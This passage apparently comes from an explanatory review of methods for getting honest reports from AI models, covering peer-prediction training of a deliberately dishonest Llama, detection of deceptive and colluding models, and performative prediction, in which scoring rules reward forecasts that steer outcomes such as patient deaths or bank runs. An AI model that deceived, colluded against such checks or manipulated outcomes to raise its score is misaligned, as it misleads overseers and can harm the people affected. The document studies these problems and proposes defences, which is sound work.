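With I = L = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The proof contains a term that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which would raise the number. The main experiments used four participants and one expert, so the case for the method at that scale depends on the experimental results.

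### Training and evaluation results

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, dishonest by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, and its accuracy fell. They then generated new answers with four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers by peer prediction, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. They trained the dishonest model on 120,000 pairs of these answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. The questions came from 85 subjects, and the training did not use the correct answers.

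Peer-prediction training recovered most of the lost accuracy. The same training recovered less when a judge model graded each answer directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer-prediction training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been made dishonest.

They also tested whether the scores could tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, some prompted to be honest and others to give false but convincing answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. It showed the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without a deceptive prompt.

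Qiu and colleagues explain this trend by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on an informant's testimony, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm. Testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone. The pattern isn't uniform, though. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got the higher score on 80% of questions. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen was the expert for a 7-billion-parameter one, the honest version got the higher score on only 44%.

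Peer prediction helps predict whether an answer is correct only when the experts are small. This table gives the correlation between each method's scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
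| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that a score's correlation with a yes/no outcome tends to be low even when the score is good. But with the two largest experts, better-scoring answers were less often correct. A developer who has a judge about as capable as the participants should probably use the judge. Peer prediction is more useful when no such judge exists. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers.

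### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different information score. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, each label its answers as correct or incorrect. The method uses the score to reward the discriminators.

1. It splits a batch of questions into two halves.
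2. For each pair of discriminators and each half, it counts how often both said "correct", how often both said "incorrect", and how often they disagreed in each direction.
3. It multiplies the two kinds of agreement together and subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement. This number is the determinant of the table of counts.
4. It multiplies the determinants from the two halves, and adds up the results over a discriminator's peers.

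If we used the essay probabilities instead of counts, honest students would get a determinant of 0.365 × 0.265 − 0.185 × 0.185 = 0.0625, and students who always said "high" would get 0. A student who inverted her reports would get −0.0625 in both halves, so the product would be the same as for honesty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their proof, which shows that every other strategy earns strictly less than honesty unless it only relabels the honest reports.

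They prove that honest reporting is a dominant strategy with at least two discriminators and four questions per batch, assuming that the questions are similar, that each discriminator treats them all alike, and that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth. They also prove that if the discriminators repeatedly adjust their answers to score higher, their behaviour converges to the honest equilibrium, assuming that they start and stay close to honest behaviour. This last assumption breaks the relabelling tie, but it builds in some of the honesty that the game is meant to produce.

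In the experiments, the discriminators had about 7 billion parameters each. The method adjusted the probabilities of their verdicts over ten rounds, without retraining the models, and then took a majority vote. The vote scored 70.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 60.0% for the best alternative method. On ARC-Challenge, which contains harder school science questions, it scored 87.0% against 78.0%. On GPQA, which contains very difficult science questions, it scored 22.5% against 18.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

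Most of the improvement came from the weaker discriminators. On ARC-Challenge, two of them rose from 57% and 60% accuracy to 86%, while the strongest rose from 83% to 85%. They were clearly learning from one another. Whether they became more honest is less clear, because the accuracy figures don't distinguish earlier lies from earlier mistakes.

### Different priors and shared errors

The shared prior matters because the scorer uses it to convert each report into a prediction. Suppose a student thinks that 90% of essays are good, while the teacher's calculation assumes 50%. She reads an essay and has a low opinion of it, but still thinks it is good with probability 0.72 and that the reference rater will say "high" with probability 0.66. If she honestly says "low", the teacher will score her as if she had forecast a 0.41 probability of "high". If she says "high", the teacher will use 0.66,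 which matches her belief, so she expects to score better by lying.

Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report their priors as well, preferably before they see the item. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, peer-prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but not in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues also found that the scores exposed deception better in scientific subjects, and suggest that models' priors differ less in those subjects.

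The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful for language models. Chen and colleagues justify it by saying that the discriminators run separately. Running them separately stops them from copying each other, but models trained on similar text may have learned the same mistakes. Two of the three discriminators belonged to the Qwen family, and one was the same model as the generator. In one example, the generator wrongly gave a mouse running from a coyote as a learned behaviour. All three discriminators accepted this at first, and two still did after the game. In another example, however, all three first rejected a correct answer and later accepted it.

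If all the models believe a common myth, peer prediction rewards them for honestly repeating it. Suppose instead that three models believe the myth, and a fourth knows both that it is false and that the others believe it. The fourth may then have an incentive to lie, because repeating the myth could predict the others' answers better than the truth would.

Miller and colleagues describe the same problem among people, citing Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "Yes Men", who tell the boss what they think the boss already believes. Miller and colleagues recommend asking about each thing separately, so that nothing else the rater knows helps to predict the next report. For the fourth model, that could mean asking it what is true and, separately, what the other models will say.

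Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed participants have an advantage because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. That is plausible, but a model can use this knowledge to predict its peers' mistakes without reporting its own answer honestly. Qiu and colleagues' theorems assume that each participant has only one private answer, so they don't cover a model that also knows what its peers will say. Language models also share many signals that take little effort to detect, such as an answer's length or how confident it sounds, and Gao and colleagues' result applies to these as much as to essay length.

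### Collusion

Both theorems of Qiu and colleagues concern a participant who deviates alone. To test what happens when several participants deviate, they varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones. When two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive participants scored better than the honest ones.

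The results were more encouraging with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert. When two of the four participants were deceptive, the honest ones scored better, but the results were mixed when three were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. By that measure, honesty scored higher overall in every mix of honest and deceptive participants.

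To test the objection that peer prediction simply rewards similarity to the majority, Qiu and colleagues used participants from three model families, half of whom were deceptive. Larger gaps between the expert and the participants still made deception easier to detect. The researchers acknowledge that collusion remains a hard problem, and propose looking for guarantees like those for computer networks that keep working when some machines send false messages.

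Their deceptive participants each wrote their own false answer rather than colluding. Colluders could agree on the same false answer, which would make their answers much easier to predict from each other. Miller and colleagues defend against collusion by choosing the reference rater at random and late, which makes it harder for people to coordinate. This would do little against copies of a single model, which may give the same false answer without communicating.

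## Predictions that change what they predict

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the report doesn't affect the outcome, and forecasts about people often do affect it. When a navigation service names one road as the fastest, drivers take it and it fills up. When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses both examples to illustrate performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where an utterance such as "I apologize" is called performative because it performs an action instead of describing one.

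Let r be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and f(r) the event's probability after the announcement. Assume that she knows how people will react, so f(r) is also her credence once she has announced r. A report r is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning that announcing it leaves it correct. Only a fixed point is honest, because any other report differs from her credence by the time people read it.

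A report r is performatively optimal if it gets the best expected score when we count its effect on the event. It is performatively stable if it gets the best expected score when we hold the event's probability fixed at f(r). Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f, because the best report when the probability is held at f(r) is f(r).

### Whether a public forecast can be correct

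In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the economy. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, which begins as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes behaviour that makes it true (quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, 2024). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability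 up the side. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the resulting probability.

Real reactions can change abruptly, though. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%. Many cases are certain unless distancing prevents them. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, while any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think the assumption of continuous reactions is so unrealistic for social life that the 1954 result rarely applies.

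Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm that may randomise can always find approximately calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if f jumps. In the Covid example, it could choose at random between forecasts just under and just over 50%, and the event would happen half the time. The forecasts would be calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone plan hospital beds. Perdomo shows that forecasts made this way can pass very demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

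### Why the honest report loses

Suppose that announcing r gives an event a probability of 0.2 + 0.5r. The only fixed point is 0.4, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For any report, the expected penalty is

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)) = r² − 2r f(r) + f(r) = 0.2 + 0.1r.

This is lowest at r = 0, so the forecaster does best by announcing that the event is impossible, although its probability is then 0.2.

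The ordinary Brier proof treats the uncertainty term as fixed, but here it is f(r)(1 − f(r)), which depends on the forecaster's report r. Announcing 0 instead of 0.4 makes her report less accurate, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but it also makes the event more predictable, which subtracts 0.08. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well, and an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards both. They are learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means pushing the world toward a state that is easier to predict.

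The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the event's probability is 0.28 + 0.3r, the fixed point is still 0.4, but the expected penalty is 0.4r² − 0.26r + 0.28. A report of 0.325 minimizes this penalty, and the event then has a probability of about 0.378. The table also includes a case of very strong influence and one in which a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as happens with traffic forecasts.

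| Probability after announcing r | Honest report | Best report (Brier) | Resulting probability | Expected penalty (honest report: 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5r | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.28 + 0.3r | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.238 |
| 0.04 + 0.9r | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 − 0.5r | 0.4 | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.239 |

In the first three rows, the forecaster understates a probability that is already below one half. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) found that when forecasts pull the probability towards themselves, forecasters do the same below one half and overstate the probability above it. The misreporting reversed direction when extreme forecasts pushed the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

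Changing to another proper rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there is a reaction function whose only fixed point, the one honest report, isn't optimal. If every announcement came true, every report would be honest, and the expected score would be G(r), the height of the rule's convex curve, which is greatest at one of the ends. If the reaction were very slightly weaker, so that only 0.4 was a fixed point, the expected scores would barely change, and a report near that end would still beat 0.4. The third row of the table shows such a case.

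They also prove that such failures are typical. If we draw a smooth reaction function at random, from a distribution that doesn't favour any particular value or slope, there is zero probability that an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point.

### How large the error can get

The tangent lines to G show what determines the error. The expected score of a report r is now the height of its tangent line at f(r):

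G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r).

Raising r slightly changes this in two ways. It tilts the line, which changes the score at the rate G″(r)(f(r) − r), and it moves the event's probability, which changes the score at the rate G′(r)f′(r). At a best report between 0 and 1 these effects cancel, so

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r).

The error equals the forecast's influence times the slope of the curve, divided by the curve's curvature. The error is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point can be optimal only if the curve is flat there or the forecast has no influence there. The Brier curve is flat only at 0.5.

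Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding upper bound for any number of outcomes. For a yes/no question and the Brier score, the error is at most half the influence, which is the largest change in the event's probability per unit change in the report. A forecast with an influence of 0.1 can be wrong by up to 5 percentage points. The logarithmic score reduces this limit to about 0.22 times the influence. In the first example, the report with the highest expected logarithmic score is about 0.18, which gives the event a probability of 0.29.

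For yes/no questions, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature at every point. The exponential curve G(r) = e^(Kr)/K has a slope-to-curvature ratio of 1/K everywhere. With K = 50, the best report in the first example is 0.42 and the event's probability is 0.41.

But the rule also makes the stakes very uneven across probabilities. With K = 50, the same small misreport loses about 4,000 times as much expected score at a probability of two thirds as at one half. A model trained with this rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight limit has stakes that grow exponentially in this way.

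With three or more outcomes, no proper rule makes the error arbitrarily small. For three outcomes, a report is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it, with contour lines like those on a map. The designer can make the surface curve sharply in the uphill direction, as the exponential rule does. But along a contour, the ratio of slope to curvature equals the radius of the contour's bend, and at least one contour must pass around a fairly large circle in the middle of the triangle, so part of it bends gently. The curvature there is small relative to the slope, so the forecaster can move her report sideways along the contour and lose little expected score. If people's reaction to this move shifts the true probabilities uphill, she gains by misreporting.

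The error that this proof shows to be unavoidable is small, roughly 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak. The theorem rules out a perfect rule but doesn't establish how good the best rule could be.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score. For yes/no questions with linear reactions, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit for every influence up to 0.5. They then generated 1,000 random linear reactions over five outcomes, and 948 finished computing. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, the same as moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The errors were usually far below the limit based on influence alone and tended to be larger when the fixed point was lopsided. Because the reactions were random, the simulations show that large errors are easy to produce but don't measure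 how often they would occur with real audiences.

### Several honest answers

Even a forecaster who reports only fixed points may have a choice to make. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of r is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

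The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points. If the newspaper prints 10%, most readers stay calm and the probability of a run is 10%. If it prints 90%, enough readers panic to make 90% correct. All three forecasts are honest, but they lead to very different chances of a run.

The scoring rule still rewards some of these answers more than others. Under the Brier score, the honest forecasts have expected penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An AI that could choose only among them would avoid 60% and be indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes/no questions, the best-scoring fixed point under any strictly proper rule is the lowest or the highest, because the curve G is convex.

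If the AI may report any number, the Brier score favours the panic, because the AI's best report is 100%. A run then has a probability of 94.6%, and the expected penalty is only 0.054. The exponential rule would bring the report closer to a fixed point, but it gives honest reports higher expected scores when the event is more probable. The designer's seemingly neutral choice of event would therefore affect the bank's prospects. The rule would favour forecasting a run with a probability near 90% if she defined the event as "a run", and near 10% if she defined it as "no run".

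Checking the forecasts against outcomes could reveal that an AI reports 0 when the probability is 0.2, but it can't reveal a choice among fixed points. If the AI announced 90% for many banks of this kind, runs would follow 90% of the time, and its record would look like that of a good forecaster with no influence.

Suppose instead that the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability the last forecast produced. The forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures like this safer, because the AI doesn't choose the fixed point to serve a goal. That seems right, but the bank's survival would depend on the first guess. Requiring honesty doesn't determine which forecast to print, so someone has to decide which outcome is better, or restrict the AI to questions with one acceptable fixed point.

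### Where forecasts have this much influence

Public forecasts about people's own choices are obvious cases of predictions that change what they predict. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works and noted that feedback from predictions is common in medicine and product recommendation but less so in weather forecasting. In one of their hospital examples, a model predicts that a patient is likely to return after discharge, so staff arrange follow-up care, which may prevent the return. In a contrasting example, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, and doctors may then withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. The review cites medical research in which such self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected survival.

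A scoring rule could reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose that a patient's probability of dying is 0.49 + 0.3r after a forecast of r. The honest forecast is 70%, because the probability of death is then also 70%. But a forecast of 85% gets the best expected Brier score, and it raises the probability of death to 74.5%. A model would have an incentive to forecast 85% only if its training scored forecasts against outcomes they had influenced. Training on old records, or scoring only answers that nobody reads, would not create that incentive.

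Nobody seems to know the size of f′ for real forecasts. In their February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had recorded how a real population responds to a range of deployed models. Experiments use invented reactions, sometimes added to real data. Deploying many models to observe their effects would be expensive and, in settings such as lending or medicine, possibly unethical. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that practitioners instead rate both the strength of a model's influence and the severity of its consequences as low, medium or high. These ratings may help practitioners decide which systems to watch, but they don't give a designer a value of f′ to use in the error bound.

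Experiments on people show that a prediction can change behaviour even when the predictor has no skill. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, let participants take both of two boxes or only the second. The first contained $1 and the second either $3 or nothing. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and had filled the second box only if it had predicted they would leave the first. In one experiment with 601 people, 42–45% gave up the certain dollar, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box.

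In another experiment, participants made the choice five times and saw the prediction after each round. The supposed AI predicted the same choice every time, yet the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the prediction also determined the money in the second box, so people who repeatedly found it empty had an ordinary reason to start taking the dollar.

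## Ways to score forecasts that people will act on

Suppose an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care, which cuts the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Under the Brier score, a model does best by forecasting exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care. Its expected penalty is then 0.13, and nine in ten of these patients die.

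The example comes from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), which proposes a remedy based on competition between models. Most remedies, including this one, start by changing the question the forecaster is asked.

### Forecasting the result of each response

The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for patients who get extra care and one for patients who don't. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij apply this idea to the epidemic in which any single forecast defeats itself. The forecaster gives the probability of many cases with social distancing and the probability without it, and policymakers choose the response with the lower probability. The correct forecast is 0% with distancing and 100% without. Policymakers impose distancing, few cases follow, and the forecast remains correct even though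 everyone has read it. Climate scientists also make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

Conditional forecasts solve the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the question. Anyone who knows the response then learns nothing more about the outcome from the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary when the designer knows only which variables affect which others. If it fails, people might react in a way that makes every possible forecast wrong.

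The condition fails if the forecast leads people to stay at home whatever the government does. It can also fail if policymakers respond to something else that affects the number of cases, such as a new variant. If they impose distancing after a mild forecast, they have probably seen something else alarming, so the likely number of cases under distancing depends on the forecast.

The list of responses must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. A model could still influence her to order something cheap by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal.

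### Lying about the option nobody takes

An ordinary scoring rule doesn't make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy, even when a correct conditional forecast exists. Suppose the hospital asks for a forecast of the death rate under both options and chooses the option with the lower forecast.

| Forecast without extra care | Forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | Patients who die | Expected Brier penalty |
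|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 20% (honest) | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% (honest) | 95% (false) | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The false forecast doesn't lower the model's score, because nobody receives the extra care and so nobody finds out that it works. Comparing forecasts with outcomes wouldn't expose the false forecast either, since 90% of the untreated patients die, as the model predicted.

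In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts from a single forecaster. Such a rule gives a higher expected score when the outcome is more predictable, whether it is good or bad, so the forecaster expects to score better if the decision-maker picks an option with a 90% chance of death than one with a 20% chance.

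The same flaw affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A company opens a separate prediction market for each option, chooses an option using the final prices, and cancels the bets about the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the forecast for wind. If she reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting solar's price.

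Boeken and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how people choose, the familiar proper scoring rules can reward a false forecast even for the option people take. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under one option and a 10% chance under another, and people take the second only if its forecast is exactly 20%. Honest forecasts lead people to take the first option, and the expected penalty is 0.25. Reporting 20% for the second option leads people to take it and lowers the expected penalty to 0.10. People don't choose this way, but a designer who wants to guarantee honest forecasts must either assume something about how people choose or change what she scores.

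### Giving every option a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues have the decision-maker choose partly at random and divide the score by the probability of choosing the option she took. Suppose the hospital takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10%. A penalty on the less likely option is then multiplied by ten but applies only 10% of the time. The model's expected penalty is therefore the sum of the expected penalties for both forecasts, whichever option the hospital prefers. Honest forecasts give an expected penalty of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, while falsely reporting 95% for extra care raises it to 0.81.

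This makes honesty strictly best for every option, and it works for markets as well as for single forecasters. But the hospital must sometimes withhold a treatment it knows is effective. Doing so for 10% of these patients would cause about seven extra deaths per hundred. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision market can't be strictly proper unless every option has some chance of being chosen.

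The hospital could reduce that chance to one in a thousand, but the rare penalties would then be a thousand times larger. Hudson points out that training a model would take more data as the chance shrinks, and that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random.

### Paying for good results

The hospital could instead ask an expert which option to take, follow her recommendation, and pay her according to how the patient does. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make it in her interest to recommend the right option and forecast its result honestly.

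They show that all such payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose the hospital offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the patient survives. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. If she recommends extra care, which gives an 80% chance of survival, she should buy shares until the price reaches 80 cents. She then expects a profit of $31.60, and the number of shares she buys shows how likely she thinks survival is. If she recommended no extra care, which gives a 10% chance, she could expect a profit of at most 45 cents.

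The payments can give her a strict incentive to be honest only about which option is best and its expected utility, meaning the average value of its outcomes to the decision-maker. If the patient can only live or die, the expected utility reveals the probability of survival. If the hospital also cares about disability, it learns the average value but not the probability of each outcome. Any further reward for accuracy would sometimes lead her to recommend a more predictable option over a better one. She also must not be able to bet against the patient, because she could then profit from bad advice.

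Boeken and colleagues show that a decision-maker can avoid this limit if she knows that the options differ in value by more than some minimum. She can reward the model for results and add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to affect the recommendation. In the hospital, survival rates differ by 0.7, so the bonus could be 0.5 × (1 − Brier penalty). The expected reward is then 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 for honest forecasts and 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555 for the lie about extra care. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to rewards that must work for all possible beliefs, including those on which two options are almost equally good.

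Rewarding an AI model for results requires someone to specify how much each outcome is worth. Hudson considers this one of the hardest parts of making AI systems safe, and adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or her ability to report them. The approach also gives the model an incentive to influence what happens, and avoiding that incentive was one reason for building a system that only makes predictions.

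### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose a second fix, which doesn't require anyone to assign values to the outcomes. Steering the event can improve a forecaster's score by lowering the part of the Brier penalty that reflects the event's uncertainty, so they estimate that part and subtract it.

The estimate requires at least two independent outcomes that followed the same forecast and the same response. If the forecast was r and a share m of n patients died, the penalty is

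(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The corrected score's average is exactly the squared difference between the forecast and the probability that results from announcing it, even with two patients. In the earlier case, where announcing r gives an event a probability of 0.2 + 0.5r, the ordinary Brier score gave a forecast of 0 a lower expected penalty than the honest forecast of 0.4. Under the corrected score, the expected penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and zero for 0.4.

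A hospital could collect enough outcomes to use this rule, but a government forecasting a single pandemic couldn't. The rule also ignores forecasts about options that nobody takes. A model that falsely reports 95% for extra care has an expected penalty of 0, the same as an honest model, so the rule removes the incentive to lie without adding one to be honest.

### Making models compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more models for conditional forecasts and score each by how much better it does than the others. With two models, each one's score is the other's Brier penalty minus its own. The scores always add up to zero, so a model gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome, because that would help the other model just as much.

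The hospital also needs a rule for when the models disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option that looks best. Suppose both models falsely report that 95% of patients die with extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and both models score 0. If one model switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care. The honest model's expected penalty is 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so the honest model gains the difference, 0.56. If a model instead falsely reports that only 5% of patients die without extra care, the hospital withholds the care and that model loses 0.72 to an honest rival.

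Hudson proves that honesty by all the models is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and receives honest forecasts about it. This avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result without requiring the decision-maker to choose at random or state what each outcome is worth. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all options alike, all outcomes alike and all models alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can give such a guarantee for all preferences. The only change allowed is to add a term that depends on the other models' reports. Hudson infers that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

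The method can handle long lists of options. The decision-maker can split the list in half, ask what would happen if she chose from each half, and repeat with the better half, so a thousand options take about ten rounds. If she wants strict incentives for honesty about options she doesn't expect to take, she can choose at random among the options she finds acceptable. Unlike the scheme of Chen, Kash and colleagues, this never requires her to risk a catastrophic option.

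The proofs assume that all the models know the true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker was more likely to choose options with higher expected value. Training took account of how each forecast affected that choice, so the models could learn to steer the decision.

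Models trained on the ordinary logarithmic score became the most accurate about the options the decision-maker chose. But their accuracy across all options fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

A single model can compete against itself. In one version, the model competed against a copy of itself that training treated as fixed. In another, random changes to the network produced two slightly different forecasts. Hudson also applied both versions to a model that had already learned to steer. The second version removed the steering faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the choice.

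### Retraining on past outcomes

A developer can also keep the same scoring rule and ignore the forecast's effects when she updates the model. She publishes a forecast, records what happens, fits the next forecast to those records as if the forecast hadn't affected them, and repeats. If a forecast of r makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.5r and she starts at 60%, her forecasts run 60%, 50%, 45%, 42.5%, approaching the fixed point of 40%. If the process settles, it settles at a fixed point, because the next forecast equals the last only at a fixed point.

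The slope of the expected Brier penalty shows what she leaves out. If f(r) is the event's probability after a forecast of r, the slope is

2(r − f(r)) + (1 − 2r)f′(r).

Retraining uses only the first term, which is zero at a fixed point. The second term comes from the forecast's influence. In this example the two terms add up to 0.1 at every r, so training that includes both lowers the forecast to 0.

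Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable forecast. In the hospital with a 70% threshold, a forecast of 90% leads to care and 20% mortality, so the next forecast is 20%. Patients then don't get that care, and the forecast returns to 90%. Conditional forecasts fix this too, since mortality among treated patients is 20% whatever the forecast was. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining is then enough, given sufficient data and a model that can represent the right answer. But every response must still have some chance of being chosen, because a hospital that treats everyone collects no records of untreated patients.

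Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might learn to aim for accuracy on historical data and keep that aim in situations where it can influence events. The developer's own choices might also select for steering. If she publishes forecasts from two models and keeps the model with the lower average penalty, she will choose the one that forecasts 0% (average penalty 0.20) over the one that forecasts 40% (0.24).

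### Fees and audits

One remedy for human experts is to investigate suspicious forecasts and fine anyone who misreported. Chan shows that adding fines to a proper scoring rule reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and any forecast moves the chance a quarter of the way towards itself. With no fine, the best report under the Brier score is 80%. If the expected fine is 1.5 times the squared difference between the report and 70%, the best report is 72.5%, and tripling the fine brings it down to 71%. Some misreporting remains because a tiny misreport adds almost nothing to the expected fine, while the gain from steering the event is roughly proportional to the size of the misreport.

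Chan therefore drops the scoring rule and pays the expert a fixed fee, minus any fine. The expert can then only lose money by misreporting, so honesty is best. But the auditor must be more likely to catch larger errors, which requires some knowledge of the correct probability. Chan also finds it unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. A developer could subtract a fine from the training reward, but would still need to know which forecasts to penalize.

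### Taking away the choice of answer

Even a model that reports only fixed points may have several to choose from. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the forecast is 10%, people stop investing and working hard, and 10% is correct. If it is 90%, everyone works harder, and 90% is correct. A forecast of 80% is also correct but unstable, since repeated updating from a slightly lower forecast would lead down to 10%. By choosing which number to report, the system decides how likely her company is to succeed. Heitzig wants to remove that decision but still let the forecast influence people, because they ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

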